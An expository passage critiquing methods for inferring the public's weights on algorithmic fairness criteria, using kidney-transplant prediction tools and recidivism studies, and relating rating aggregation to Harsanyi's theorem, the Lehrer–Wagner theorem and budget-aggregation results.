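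Participants judged a tool that estimates how likely it is that a kidney offer for each patient will be accepted. They saw ten cases, each with one deceased donor and ten potential recipients. A table listed every recipient's age, race, gender, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the hospital, along with the tool's estimate and the surgeon's decision. For each case, participants rated the tool's fairness from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair), with separate questions about older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and everyone else. The questions did not mention any fairness criteria.

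The method assumes that each participant has hidden weights on six criteria, none of them negative, which sum to 1. For each criterion the analyst computes a signed gap, meaning one group's rate minus the other's. A gap runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means equal treatment, unlike the criterion scores in the running example, where 1 is best. The paper prints an illustrative case with seven men and three women, in which the surgeon gave the kidney to one of the women. If an estimate of at least 50% counts as a prediction of acceptance, the gaps between men and women are as follows:

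| Criterion | Rate it compares | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Predicted acceptances among all patients | 6/7 | 3/3 | −0.14 |
| Calibration | Transplants among predicted acceptances | 0/6 | 1/3 | −0.33 |
| Accuracy equality | Correct predictions among all patients | 1/7 | 1/3 | −0.19 |
| Predictive equality | Predicted acceptances among patients without a transplant | 6/7 | 2/2 | −0.14 |
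| Equal opportunity | Predicted acceptances among transplant patients | 0/0 | 1/1 | none |
| "Overall misclassification rate" | Predicted refusals among transplant patients | 0/0 | 0/1 | none |

A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the surgeon's decision, because the patients' long-term results take years to record. Calibration here means its yes/no form, which earlier sections called predictive parity.

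Participant n's overall impression of case m is the weighted sum of the gaps:

ψ_nm = Σ_l β_nl × φ_l(m)

where β_nl is the participant's weight on criterion l and φ_l(m) is the gap. A sum near 0 means the tool seems fair, and a sum near 1 or −1 means it seems unfair. The method divides the distance from 0 into seven equal slices. A sum within 1/7 of zero corresponds to an answer of 7, a sum between 1/7 and 2/7 to a 6, and so on down to 1. With the weights that the study eventually estimated for gender, and the two missing gaps set to zero, the illustrative case gives a sum of −0.16 and an answer of 6. Someone who cared only about calibration would answer 5.

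Because people are not this precise, the model blurs the weighted sum with random noise. It then calculates u_i, the probability that the blurred sum falls in the slice for answer i, and sets the chance of giving that answer to

P(i) = e^(λu_i) / Σ_j e^(λu_j)

A higher λ makes the likeliest slice stand out more, and a λ of 0 makes all seven answers equally likely.

This account assumes that participants do a lot of mental work. Participants did not receive the rates in the table above, and few people would work out six of them from a list of ten patients. The estimated weights show which mixture of gaps best predicts people's answers, but not that people had those gaps in mind.

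### One set of weights for everyone

Although the model gives each participant hidden weights, the algorithm never estimates them. It looks for a single set of social weights β that would best predict everybody's answers. If s_nm is participant n's answer to case m and p_m(β) is the answer that the social weights predict, the algorithm minimises

L(β) = (1/M) Σ_m (1/N) Σ_n (s_nm − p_m(β))²

over the M cases and N participants. It starts from random weights and works out which small change would reduce the error fastest. After taking a step in that direction, it moves to the nearest weights that are not negative and sum to 1, then repeats the process.

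Squared error builds averaging into the result. For any one case, with s̄ as the participants' mean answer,

(1/N) Σ_n (s_n − p)² = (s̄ − p)² + (1/N) Σ_n (s_n − s̄)²

The last term measures how much participants disagree. The weights don't affect it, so the algorithm can only bring its prediction p closer to the mean answer. Ten people who all answer 4 have the same effect on the weights as five who answer 1 and five who answer 7. In the 2024 version, the prediction is a list of seven probabilities, one for each answer. The mean then becomes the share of participants who gave each answer, which distinguishes a split from a consensus. But the algorithm still has to fit both groups with one set of weights, and it ignores whether the same people gave the low answers every time.

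The identity also explains why adding participants or cases barely reduced the error in Telukunta's simulations. Adding participants makes the mean answer more reliable but does not reduce the disagreement between people.

In the running example, the five raters' mean ratings are 0.536 for A and 0.66 for B. Solving the three equations with those numbers gives social weights of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, which are exactly the averages of the five raters' own weights. But no rater's weight for demographic parity is near 0.44, since three raters give it 0.2 or less and the other two give it 0.8 or more.

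Telukunta calls the model a mixed logit, which economists who study consumer choice normally use to estimate how weights vary across a population. The kidney study does not report this variation, so readers cannot tell whether its social weights describe most participants or almost none of them.

### Results for two transplant tools

The 2024 study estimated a separate set of social weights for each comparison between groups:

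| Criterion | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Predictive equality | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Statistical parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| "Overall misclassification rate" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Calibration | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Telukunta concluded that accuracy equality and predictive equality are the criteria that matter most to the public. Because the tool has only small gaps on both, Telukunta inferred that participants saw it as reasonably fair.

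Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, applied the approach to a tool that American transplant surgeons have used since January 2023. The tool predicts how long a patient who turns down a kidney would wait for another good offer, and how likely the patient is to die first. Because these predictions are numbers on a continuous scale, the study replaced the six criteria with numerical versions of independence, separation and sufficiency. Each measures how far apart two groups' probability distributions are with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. As before, the surgeon's decision served as the outcome.

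| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Social weights, in the same order | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.40 | 7 |
| Race | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.14, 0.44, 0.42 | 7 |
| Age | 4.10 | 3.66 | 1.08 | 0.27, 0.39, 0.34 | 1 |

The paper reports a strong preference for separation and sufficiency. This fits the weights for race, but the weights for gender and age are each close to a third. The paper also reports that the public considers the tool completely fair by gender and race and completely unfair by age. However, the last column contains the fitted model's predicted answers, not the participants' average ratings.

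### Three camps and an unstable answer

Telukunta and colleagues also tested the algorithm on simulated participants with preset weights. When every simulated person cared only about independence, the algorithm gave independence a weight of about 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. When 33% cared only about independence, 33% only about separation and 34% only about sufficiency, the criterion with the most social weight changed from one run to the next. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a clear majority, which left several sets of weights with similarly low error.

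The seven-point scale is a more likely cause of this than averaging. Averaging alone would not cause it, because if the three camps gave exact ratings of sufficiently varied cases, the best-fitting weights would be 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 every time. But in the 2025 version the model predicts a whole number from 1 to 7, and very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Suppose the raters in the running example had to use a similar scale, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal slices. Weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 give algorithm A a rating of 0.65 and B a rating of 0.62. Weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 give both a rating of 0.62. All four ratings fall in the fifth slice, so an analyst who saw only the answers could not tell whether equal opportunity had nearly all the weight or none.

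The 2024 version had a related weakness. It worked from random starting weights but did not converge properly when all six criteria started with equal weight. Anyone using the method should run it from many starting points and publish the range of results. If the range is wide, the ratings have not determined a single set of social weights. This is most likely when people are evenly divided, which is also when a group most needs a procedure for combining their views.

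### Gaps that cancel out

Statisticians call a weight "identified" if the data can distinguish its value from other possible values. The formulas in the 2024 study make several of its weights hard to identify, even if participants think exactly as the model assumes.

One problem is that gaps with opposite signs can cancel out. Suppose a tool has a gap of +0.5 on one criterion and −0.5 on another, and a participant gives each criterion half the weight. The weighted sum is 0, so the model predicts an answer of 7, completely fair. If the participant put all the weight on either criterion, the model would predict 4. Some people might accept this offsetting, for instance if one group gets more favourable predictions and the other gets more accurate ones. But the signs do not consistently show which group is worse off, because a higher rate of predicted acceptance is usually good for a group, while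 a higher rate of missed acceptances is bad for it. Using the absolute value of each gap would prevent the cancellation.

Equal opportunity and the "overall misclassification rate" cancel out completely. The name of the latter is misleading, because the formula counts only patients who received a transplant and gives the share whom the tool had predicted would not. That share and the true positive rate always add up to 1. If the equal opportunity gap is 0.46, as it was for gender, the other gap must be −0.46. Together, the two criteria add

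β_EO × φ_EO + β_OMR × (−φ_EO) = (β_EO − β_OMR) × φ_EO

to the weighted sum. The ratings therefore carry information only about the difference between the two weights. (If the formula had covered all misclassified patients, as the name implies, the criterion would have mirrored accuracy equality instead.)

The rule that weights sum to 1 can resolve this, but only if the ratings determine the other four weights. The published estimates for age give 0.45 to accuracy equality, 0.007 to equal opportunity and 0.01 to the misnamed criterion. Suppose the accuracy gap is zero in every case, which slightly exaggerates what the study found. Moving 0.4 from accuracy equality to the other two, 0.2 to each, would then leave every predicted answer unchanged. The new weights would be 0.05, 0.207 and 0.21, giving equal opportunity about four times the weight of accuracy equality. The estimates are therefore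 weaker evidence than they appear for the paper's claim that equal opportunity plays little part in the public's view of kidney placement.

Many of the cases also contained no information about equal opportunity. A donor's kidneys go to at most two people, and when only one of the ten listed patients has a transplant, the group that patient doesn't belong to has no transplant patients. Its true positive rate is then zero divided by zero, as it was for men in the illustrative case.

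### Weight on criteria the tool already meets

Suppose participants gave the tool high ratings for reasons unrelated to the six criteria, perhaps because they trusted medical software. To predict ratings of 7, the algorithm would need a weighted sum close to 0, which it could get by putting the weight on criteria with small gaps. The results would look like evidence that the public cares most about the criteria on which the tool already does well.

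The 2024 estimates mostly fit this pattern. Accuracy equality and predictive equality had small gaps and together received 82% of the weight for age, 72% for gender and 57% for race. Equal opportunity had gaps of about half the possible range for age and gender and received almost no weight. Calibration is the exception. The tool had no overall gap on it, yet its weights were only 0, 0.02 and 0.10, possibly because a gap can average out to zero across ten cases and still be large in each of them. In the illustrative case, calibration had the largest gap. This explanation is a guess, and the calibration result remains the best evidence that the weights reflect more than high ratings.

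Better-chosen cases could distinguish between the two explanations. All ten cases came from a single tool, so participants never saw one that did well on equal opportunity and badly on accuracy. An assessor could construct such cases and check whether ratings fall when accuracy equality gets worse while the other criteria stay the same.

An uneven mix of cases causes a further problem when people do not think in weighted sums. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) shows that the coefficients of a linear model fitted to people's evaluations can be a misleading measure of each criterion's importance if some combinations of criteria appear more often than others, even when the evaluations contain no noise. Suppose a rater calls an algorithm fair only if it passes both of two tests, so the tests matter equally. She sees 10 algorithms that pass both, 30 that pass only the first and 10 that pass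 only the second, and an analyst codes her verdicts as 1 for fair and 0 for unfair. The best-fitting weighted sum gives the first test a coefficient of 1/7 and the second 3/7. The second test seems three times as important only because she saw more algorithms that failed it. The combined metrics that people built in the last of the Glasgow studies all worked this way.

### Rescaling the size of the unfairness away

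Kullback-Leibler divergences can be very large, so the 2025 study rescales them to run from 0 to 1 before applying the weights. Its formula is

rescaled score = (largest − own) / (largest − smallest)

where "largest" and "smallest" refer to the divergences on the three criteria within the same case. The worst criterion in every case therefore scores 0 and the best scores 1, however good or bad the tool is overall. Dividing all three age divergences by 100 would make the tool almost perfectly fair by age without changing a single rescaled score. The formula also runs in the wrong direction, because Telukunta and colleagues interpret a weighted sum near 0 as fair, although 0 is the score of the worst criterion.

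The published figures allow a rough check of what this does to the verdicts. The study rescales each case separately, while its table summarises all ten, so the calculation below, which ignores the noise, only approximates the model's own:

| | Sum after rescaling | Implied answer | Sum without rescaling | Implied answer | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.61 | 3 | 0.12 | 7 | 7 |
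| Race | 0.49 | 4 | 0.13 | 7 | 7 |
| Age | 0.40 | 5 | 2.90 | 1 | 1 |

With rescaling, the tool looks fairest by age, which is the opposite of the published result. Reversing the scale would change the answers to 5, 4 and 3, which are in the right order but don't include a 7 or a 1. Without rescaling, all three answers match the published ones. The paper does not mention skipping the rescaling, but its formula for improving the weights also uses the original divergences, so the software may have done the same.

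That would rescue the verdicts but make one of them uninformative. All three age divergences are above 1, so any weights that sum to 1 give a weighted sum above 1, at or beyond the unfair end of the scale. The model would therefore output 1 for age however the participants had rated the tool. The paper bases practical advice on this verdict. It argues that doctors have good medical reasons to treat older patients differently, and urges the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the tool, to explain those reasons to a distrustful public. The participants' average ratings by age would be much better evidence of distrust.

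### Estimating each person first

An analyst can avoid some of these difficulties by estimating every person's view separately and combining the estimates afterwards. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, did this for a hypothetical system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They did not ask about existing fairness criteria. They built a new one for each participant from three ingredients:

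- circumstance (c): features that should make no difference to what happens to a defendant, such as race;
- desert (d): a score for how much leniency a defendant deserves;
- utility (u): a score for how much a defendant gains or loses from the decision.

On this approach, a system is fair if equally deserving people have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. Formally, the distribution of utility u must be the same for every circumstance c once desert d is fixed. Many familiar criteria are special cases. For example, the condition becomes equalized odds if desert is whether the defendant will reoffend, utility is the system's prediction, and circumstance is group membership.

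Ninety people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each answered 55 questions. Five asked whether a given feature could acceptably influence a decision. Another 25 showed two defendants and asked which one deserved more leniency, and the last 25 asked which one would benefit more from the system's decision. The two defendants in a pair differed in at most two features, to keep the comparison manageable. Yaghini and colleagues assumed that a participant with desert weights δ chooses defendant 1 over defendant 2 with probability

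Φ(δ · (x₁ − x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ list the defendants' features, including whether they will reoffend, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the defendants are equally deserving, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as defendant 1 becomes more deserving. The researchers then found the weights that made each participant's own answers most likely. They had settled on 25 questions after simulations showed that this was enough to recover a person's weights with about 90% accuracy.

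These weights apply to features of defendants, so they can't replace the weights on fairness criteria in the basic model. But a lender could follow the same order of work by asking each rater to compare pairs of algorithms with different criterion scores, estimating that rater's weights, and only then choosing an aggregation rule. If the rule turned out to be poor, the lender could try another without collecting new answers.

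Estimating weights for each person also shows how groups disagree. On average, participants thought being non-white made a defendant somewhat more deserving of leniency, with a weight of 0.11, but the weight was 0.16 among liberals and 0.01 among conservatives. Participants under 40 favoured leniency for defendants under 25, with a weight of 0.18, while older participants gave youth a weight of −0.03. The kidney studies could not have detected such differences, because their algorithm produces only one set of weights.

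In answer to the separate questions, most participants said that race and gender should not influence decisions, yet the average desert weights favoured non-white and female defendants. Some people may hold a principle that they do not apply to particular cases. It is also possible that nobody was inconsistent, because the average would be above zero if most people gave race no weight and a minority gave it a lot. Unlike a single social average, the distribution of individual weights can help to distinguish these explanations.

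Estimating each person's weights separately requires a longer questionnaire. In the kidney studies each person gave ten answers per comparison between groups, which is very little information for estimating six weights that sum to 1. Yaghini and colleagues offer a compromise for such situations. Their simpler aggregation method uses a majority vote to decide which features count as circumstances and averages everyone's desert and utility weights. Their other method estimates the individual and social weights together, and requires each person's weights to lie within a distance λ of the social ones. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the kidney model.) At λ = 0 everyone must have the same weights, as in the kidney studies, which estimated one social set. As λ grows, each person's answers count for more, until the estimates are effectively separate.

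The two methods gave broadly similar social weights in the defendant study, except that the joint method put much more weight on the number of previous convictions. Most participants agreed that having more convictions made a defendant less deserving of leniency, and Yaghini and colleagues had expected this result because the joint method favours points of agreement.

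## Averaging ratings and averaging weights

In the running example, the average ratings led back to the averages of the raters' own weights. This happens whenever raters share the same criterion scores and rate by weighted sums. With w_ik for weights and x_k for criterion scores, as before,

(1/n) Σ_i r_i = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k w_ik × x_k

= Σ_k [(1/n) Σ_i w_ik] × x_k

The first line substitutes the definition of a rating, and the second adds up the same terms in a different order. The square brackets contain the average weight on criterion k. A lender can therefore average the ratings, or average the weights and rate the algorithm once:

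| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five ratings | (0.77 + 0.66 + 0.68 + 0.32 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.536 | (0.56 + 0.61 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.78) / 5 = 0.66 |
| One rating with the average weights | 0.44 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.7 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.536 | 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.66 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the collective verdict is that A is unfair and B is fair. Three of the five raters consider A fair and rank it first, but R4 and R5 rate it so low that its average falls below the threshold.

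The choice between averaging ratings and averaging weights can still matter in practice. A lender that averages weights can publish the averages before anyone has built an algorithm, while averaging ratings works even for people who cannot state their weights.

The proof requires each rating to be linear in the rater's weights, but not in the criterion scores. Suppose everyone thinks that raising demographic parity from 0.2 to 0.4 matters more than raising it from 0.8 to 1. The analyst can replace each score with its square root, and averaging the ratings will still give the same result as averaging the weights, as long as all raters use the same curve. The results diverge if raters use different curves or combine the criteria in some way other than a weighted sum. Someone who thinks that a high score cannot make up for a very low one might raise each score to the power of its weight and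 multiply the results. If all five raters did this, their ratings of A would average 0.48, but a single rating with the average weights would be 0.43. The two methods also give different results when raters disagree about the scores, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. In such cases, averaging the ratings keeps the way each person reached a judgement, while averaging the weights applies one formula to everybody.

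### Harsanyi's theorem

One reason for a lender to prefer averaging to other rules comes from a theorem about uncertain prospects that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Fairness assessments usually involve uncertainty, since nobody knows exactly how an algorithm will treat next year's applicants. Economists describe an uncertain prospect as a lottery, such as a 50% chance of one set of criterion scores and a 50% chance of another.

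Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, state the theorem with three assumptions:

- Expected utility: each person's preferences, and the group's, fit a scale on which the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too.
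- Independent prospects: for each person, there is a pair of lotteries that matters only to that person, because everyone else is indifferent between them.

There are then unique positive numbers a_i and a constant c such that the group's value for every lottery p is

v_0(p) = Σ_i a_i × v_i(p) + c

where v_i(p) is person i's value. The number a_i is that person's influence, a word that keeps it apart from the weight of a criterion. A more modest assumption, Pareto indifference, is enough for the formula itself: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. But some influences may then be zero or negative.

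In the proof, Pareto indifference implies that the group's value depends only on the list of individual values, because everyone is indifferent between two lotteries with the same list. Expected utility implies that an even mixture of two lotteries has a value halfway between theirs, for each person and for the group. The function that turns individual values into the group's value must therefore preserve halfway points and all other mixtures, which only a weighted sum plus a constant does.

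Suppose one rater gives algorithm C a rating of 1 and algorithm D a rating of 0, a second rater does the reverse, and both rate algorithm E at 0.5. A coin toss between C and D gives both raters an expected rating of 0.5, the same as E, so the group must be indifferent between the coin toss and E. Averaging meets this requirement because it gives both options a collective score of 0.5. Taking the lowest rating does not, because it gives E a score of 0.5 but gives C and D, and therefore the coin toss, a score of 0.

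Real groups will rarely meet such conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that slightly violates the Pareto principle is still close to a weighted sum.

### From criteria to people

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies Harsanyi's theorem to a single evaluator who cares about several measures of fairness and accuracy. The evaluator chooses a utility function u_M for each measure M, which records how much different values of that measure are worth. For each measure, Kinney then imagines a person who cares about nothing else. If all these imaginary people are indifferent between two lotteries over the measures, the evaluator must be indifferent as well. It follows that

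overall value = α + Σ_M w_M × u_M

where α is a constant. If each utility equals the criterion score, α is 0 and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, this is the individual rating in the basic model. Kinney's argument therefore supports the step from criteria to a rating, which had so far rested mainly on convenience.

Kinney points out that the conclusion also holds for utility functions that depend on several measures at once. Someone who requires an algorithm to meet two criteria together can include a utility function that equals 1 when it meets both and 0 otherwise. The overall value is then linear in the utilities but not in the criterion scores, so the theorem does not count against the combined metrics that participants built in the Glasgow studies.

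Kinney applies the formula to the COMPAS data and leaves the choice of weights to moral and political debate. He also warns that an overall value means little except in comparison with others. Doubling every value or adding the same constant to each changes no comparison, so the theorem doesn't justify treating 0.6, or any other number, as the threshold for fairness.

Combining the ratings of real people, rather than Kinney's imaginary raters, requires further assumptions. Their ratings must be expected utilities, so a rater who gives an algorithm 0.7 must value it as much as a 70% chance of a perfectly fair algorithm and a 30% chance of a wholly unfair one. Questionnaires with a seven-point scale do not test whether this holds.

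The raters must also agree on the probabilities. Otherwise they may favour the same algorithm for incompatible reasons. R1 might expect it to score high on calibration and low on demographic parity, while R5 expects the reverse. They cannot both be right, so their agreement is a poor guide for the group. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses it as a limitation of Pareto conditions.

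### Objections to Harsanyi's argument

The coin toss between C and D also illustrates an objection to the theorem. Whichever way the coin lands, one rater will consider the result completely unfair, whereas both consider E half fair. Kinney takes up Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's argument that agreement matters after the uncertainty is resolved (ex post), not before (ex ante). A group might therefore have good reason to avoid a lottery that could leave one member very badly off, even if everyone is indifferent beforehand.

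Kinney concedes that this is a powerful argument when the utilities measure real people's well-being, since a gain for one person does not make up for a loss to another. But nobody suffers when an imaginary person who cares only about calibration is disappointed. He adds that if such people existed, we would regard them as "viciously myopic".

This reply is only partly convincing. A criterion is not a person, but a very low score on equal opportunity means the algorithm rejected many creditworthy applicants from one group. An evaluator can partly account for this by choosing a utility function that drops steeply at low scores, which makes gambles on that criterion less attractive.

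Kinney's reply does not apply when the raters are real people, but the objection also changes, because a rating of 0 from R5 means that R5 considers the algorithm unfair, not that R5 is badly off. The objection is therefore strongest for panels of loan applicants, whose ratings may reflect harm to themselves.

A more technical objection concerns the choice of Pareto principle. The weak Pareto principle requires the group to prefer one lottery to another only when every member strictly prefers it. Kinney cites a 1993 result by John Weymark showing that if this principle replaces Pareto indifference, the overall value need not be a weighted sum. For example, two people who disagree about every choice never strictly prefer the same lottery, so weak Pareto does not restrict the group's preferences. Kinney responds that Pareto indifference is well justified for measures of fairness and accuracy.

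A stronger response uses the fact that Kinney's imaginary people all prefer an algorithm that does better on every measure. Given this agreement, Pareto indifference follows from weak Pareto. Suppose everyone is indifferent between lotteries p and q, but the group prefers p. If we mix q with a tiny chance of one outcome, and p with the same chance of another outcome that everyone likes less, then everyone strictly prefers the altered q. By weak Pareto, the group must prefer it too. But if the chance is small enough, the group still prefers the altered p, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning works for the five raters, who all prefer an algorithm that scores 0.5 on every criterion to one that scores 0.3 on every criterion.

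In 1976, Amartya Sen questioned whether Harsanyi's sum has any meaning as a measure of welfare. Weymark later formalised the argument, and Karni and Weymark explain it. Expected utility theory starts from preferences between lotteries, and many different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. Harsanyi's formula uses numbers whose expected values rank the lotteries in order of preference, but those numbers may not measure welfare.

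Suppose R1 thinks an algorithm is halfway between wholly unfair and perfectly fair. R1 also dislikes risk, and would exchange the algorithm for a gamble between a perfectly fair one and a wholly unfair one only if the chance of the fair one were at least 80%. On a scale from 0 (wholly unfair) to 1 (perfectly fair), expected utility theory then assigns the algorithm a value of 0.8, although R1 considers it half fair. An average of such values mixes judgements about fairness with attitudes to risk. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) makes the related criticism that Harsanyi's condition forces society to have the same attitude to risk as individuals, so it cannot be more cautious than they are.

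Karni and Weymark accept that expected utility theory alone cannot answer Sen's objection. They add the ethical assumption that the numbers revealed by people's choices between lotteries are the right ones for comparing gains and losses. They defend this assumption partly on the grounds that these numbers are natural and simple to use, but admit that their defences are contentious.

Sen's doubt is less damaging to a fairness verdict, which need not measure welfare. But it still limits what Harsanyi's theorem can justify, because the theorem supports adding up numbers derived from people's choices between lotteries, and these may differ from the ratings they give on a questionnaire.

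### Averaging weights that sum to 1

Another argument for averaging involves no lotteries. It concerns weights instead of ratings, and it uses the fact that each person's weights sum to 1. Philosophers know the result as the Lehrer–Wagner theorem, after Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. Fioravanti (2024), in *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation*, states a version that János Aczél and co-authors proved in 1984. Suppose there are at least three criteria, the social weights must sum to 1, and the rule meets two conditions:

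- Independence: the social weight on a criterion depends only on the raters' weights for that criterion.
- Zero unanimity: if every rater gives a criterion zero weight, its social weight is zero.

The rule must then be a weighted average, in which each rater has the same influence on every criterion:

social weight on k = Σ_i a_i × w_ik

The influences a_i are non-negative and sum to 1.

To see why, suppose every rater moves all their weight on equal opportunity to demographic parity and leaves calibration alone. By independence, the social weight on calibration stays the same. By zero unanimity, the social weight on equal opportunity falls to zero. Since the total must still be 1, demographic parity gains exactly what equal opportunity loses. Let y and z be the lists of the raters' original weights on demographic parity and equal opportunity, and let f and g be the functions that produce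 the two social weights. Then

f(y + z) = f(y) + g(z)

If y is zero, this becomes f(z) = g(z). Both criteria therefore have the same function, and f(y + z) = f(y) + f(z). A function with this property whose values stay between 0 and 1 must multiply each rater's weight by a fixed non-negative number and add the results. These numbers sum to 1, because if every rater gives all their weight to one criterion, that criterion must get all of the social weight. With only two criteria the proof fails, because there is no third criterion to hold constant.

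The geometric mean shows the problems that arise without independence. Taking the geometric mean of the five raters' weights on each criterion and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives social weights of 0.58 on demographic parity, 0.42 on equal opportunity and 0 on calibration. R5's zero weight on calibration is enough to remove it from the collective verdict. If R5 moved 0.01 from equal opportunity to calibration, the social weight on demographic parity would fall from 0.58 to 0.46, even though no rater had changed their weight on it.

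Independence and zero unanimity are both reasonable for a fixed list of distinct criteria, but independence is less convincing when criteria overlap. A person who cares about equal opportunity may put some weight on it directly and some on equalized odds, which includes it, so the two weights have to be interpreted together. Zero unanimity can also be harmful if raters left out a criterion because none of them had thought of it.

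A coarse scale causes a different problem. Bradley (2012), in *Realistic opinion aggregation*, shows that if opinions can take only finitely many values, the only rules that satisfy conditions of this kind are dictatorships, which always copy one person. Suppose all weights, including the social ones, must be multiples of 0.1. When one rater moves 0.1 from one criterion to another, the social weights must then move by a whole number of tenths, possibly zero. Every rater's influence must therefore be a whole number, and since influences are non-negative and sum to 1, one rater has all of it. Giving the social weights a finer scale than the individual ones solves this. The raters in the running example state their weights in tenths, but their average weights are 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28.

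The Lehrer–Wagner theorem does not exclude dictatorship even on a fine scale, because a rule that copies rater R1's weights satisfies both conditions. Adding anonymity excludes dictatorship and gives each of the n raters an influence of 1/n.

### What singles out the plain average

Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Score*, study how a town might divide its budget when each resident proposes a division. Fairness weights have the same mathematical form, with criteria in place of budget items. Elkind and colleagues compare eight rules on ten conditions. The plain average meets eight of the conditions, more than any other rule. They also identify several sets of conditions that only the plain average meets:

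| Conditions | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| Anonymity, independence, score-unanimity | 3 or more |
| Score-representation, independence | 3 or more |
| Anonymity, score-unanimity, weak convexity | Any |
| Anonymity, score-unanimity, continuity, separate totals | 4 or more |

Score-unanimity requires that if all raters give a criterion the same weight, the group gives it that weight too. Zero unanimity is the special case in which the shared weight is zero, so the result in the first row follows from the Lehrer–Wagner theorem and anonymity. Elkind and colleagues prove it differently. They first show that if one of n raters gives a criterion some weight and the others give it none, the group must give it that weight divided by n. They then add the other raters' contributions one at a time.

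Score-representation guarantees minorities of raters some influence on the social weights. If k of the n raters give a criterion a weight of at least γ, its social weight must be at least γ × k/n. In the running example, two of the five raters give demographic parity a weight of at least 0.8, so its social weight must be at least 0.32. Averaging gives it 0.44, which meets this requirement.

This guarantee leaves little freedom in choosing the social weights. Suppose one of five raters splits their weight evenly between demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the other four split theirs evenly between calibration and equal opportunity. Score-representation requires social weights of at least 0.1 on demographic parity, 0.5 on equal opportunity and 0.4 on calibration. These minimums add up to 1, so each social weight must equal its minimum, which is also the average. Independence extends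 the result to other profiles, so the two conditions together imply that raters have equal influence, although this is not an explicit part of either.

Weak convexity requires that if two profiles lead to the same social weights, any blend of them does too. To prove that the social weights are the average of the five raters' weights, we can rotate those weights through five arrangements, so that each rater holds each set once. By anonymity, all five arrangements lead to the same social weights, and by weak convexity, so does an equal blend of them. In that blend every rater holds the average weights, so by score-unanimity the social weights must be the average.

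The last set of conditions covers rules that compute a separate total for each criterion and then rescale the totals to sum to 1. Continuity means that tiny changes by raters never make the social weights jump. If everyone agrees on the weight of a fourth criterion, score-unanimity fixes the rescaling factor, and the rule must treat the other three independently. With only three criteria, as in the running example, both averaging and a rule based on medians meet the conditions.

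The two conditions that the average fails are strategyproofness, because a rater can gain by exaggerating, and Pareto optimality. For both, Elkind and colleagues assume that each rater wants the social weights to be as close as possible to their own, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose three raters have weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is about (0.17, 0.33, 0.5). Social weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5) would match the first rater's exactly and be no further from the other two raters' weights than the average is. The average's failure of Pareto optimality does not conflict with Harsanyi's theorem, which is about preferences between algorithms, not between sets of weights. A rater who cares mainly about which algorithm the lender uses may not mind which of these two sets of social weights is chosen.

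All these results apply to weights, which sum to 1, unlike overall ratings. For example, R2 rates A at 0.66 and B at 0.61. The results extend to ratings only through the identity at the start, so a lender that collects only overall scores cannot rely on them.

### Comparability and rescaling

Averaging ratings also depends on the raters' scales being comparable. Suppose R5 never rates below half marks, and reports 0.5 + 0.5r instead of each original rating r. R5's ratings become 0.625 for A and 0.89 for B. The average for A rises from 0.536 to 0.611, which changes the collective verdict on A from unfair to fair, even though R5's opinion of A may not have changed.

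Rescaling can also change which algorithm has the higher average. If R4 and R5 both compress their ratings into the range from 0.5 to 0.75, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.63. Both raters still prefer B, but the gaps between their ratings are now too small to outweigh the other three raters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies assumptions about comparability by the changes to people's numbers that leave their information intact. Three of its categories matter for averages of ratings:

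| What the raters' scales share | Harmless changes to rater i's ratings | Ranking by average | Average against a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a_i × r + b_i | Can change | Can change |
| The size of a unit | a × r + b_i | Stays the same | Can change |
| The unit and the starting point | a × r + b | Stays the same | Stays the same if the threshold changes in the same way |

Here a and a_i are positive multipliers (a_i no longer stands for an influence), and b and b_i are amounts to add. Numbers with a subscript can differ between raters.

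In the second row, differences in how strict or lenient the raters are do not affect the ranking. Adding 0.2 to all of R4's and R5's ratings raises both averages by 0.08, so B stays 0.124 ahead. But A's average rises to 0.616, which passes the threshold. Calling an algorithm fair therefore requires more comparability between raters than calling it fairer than another.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies to three or more options when different people's ratings are not comparable at all. No rule, averaging or otherwise, can at once handle every profile of ratings, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only the ratings of those two, and avoid a dictator.

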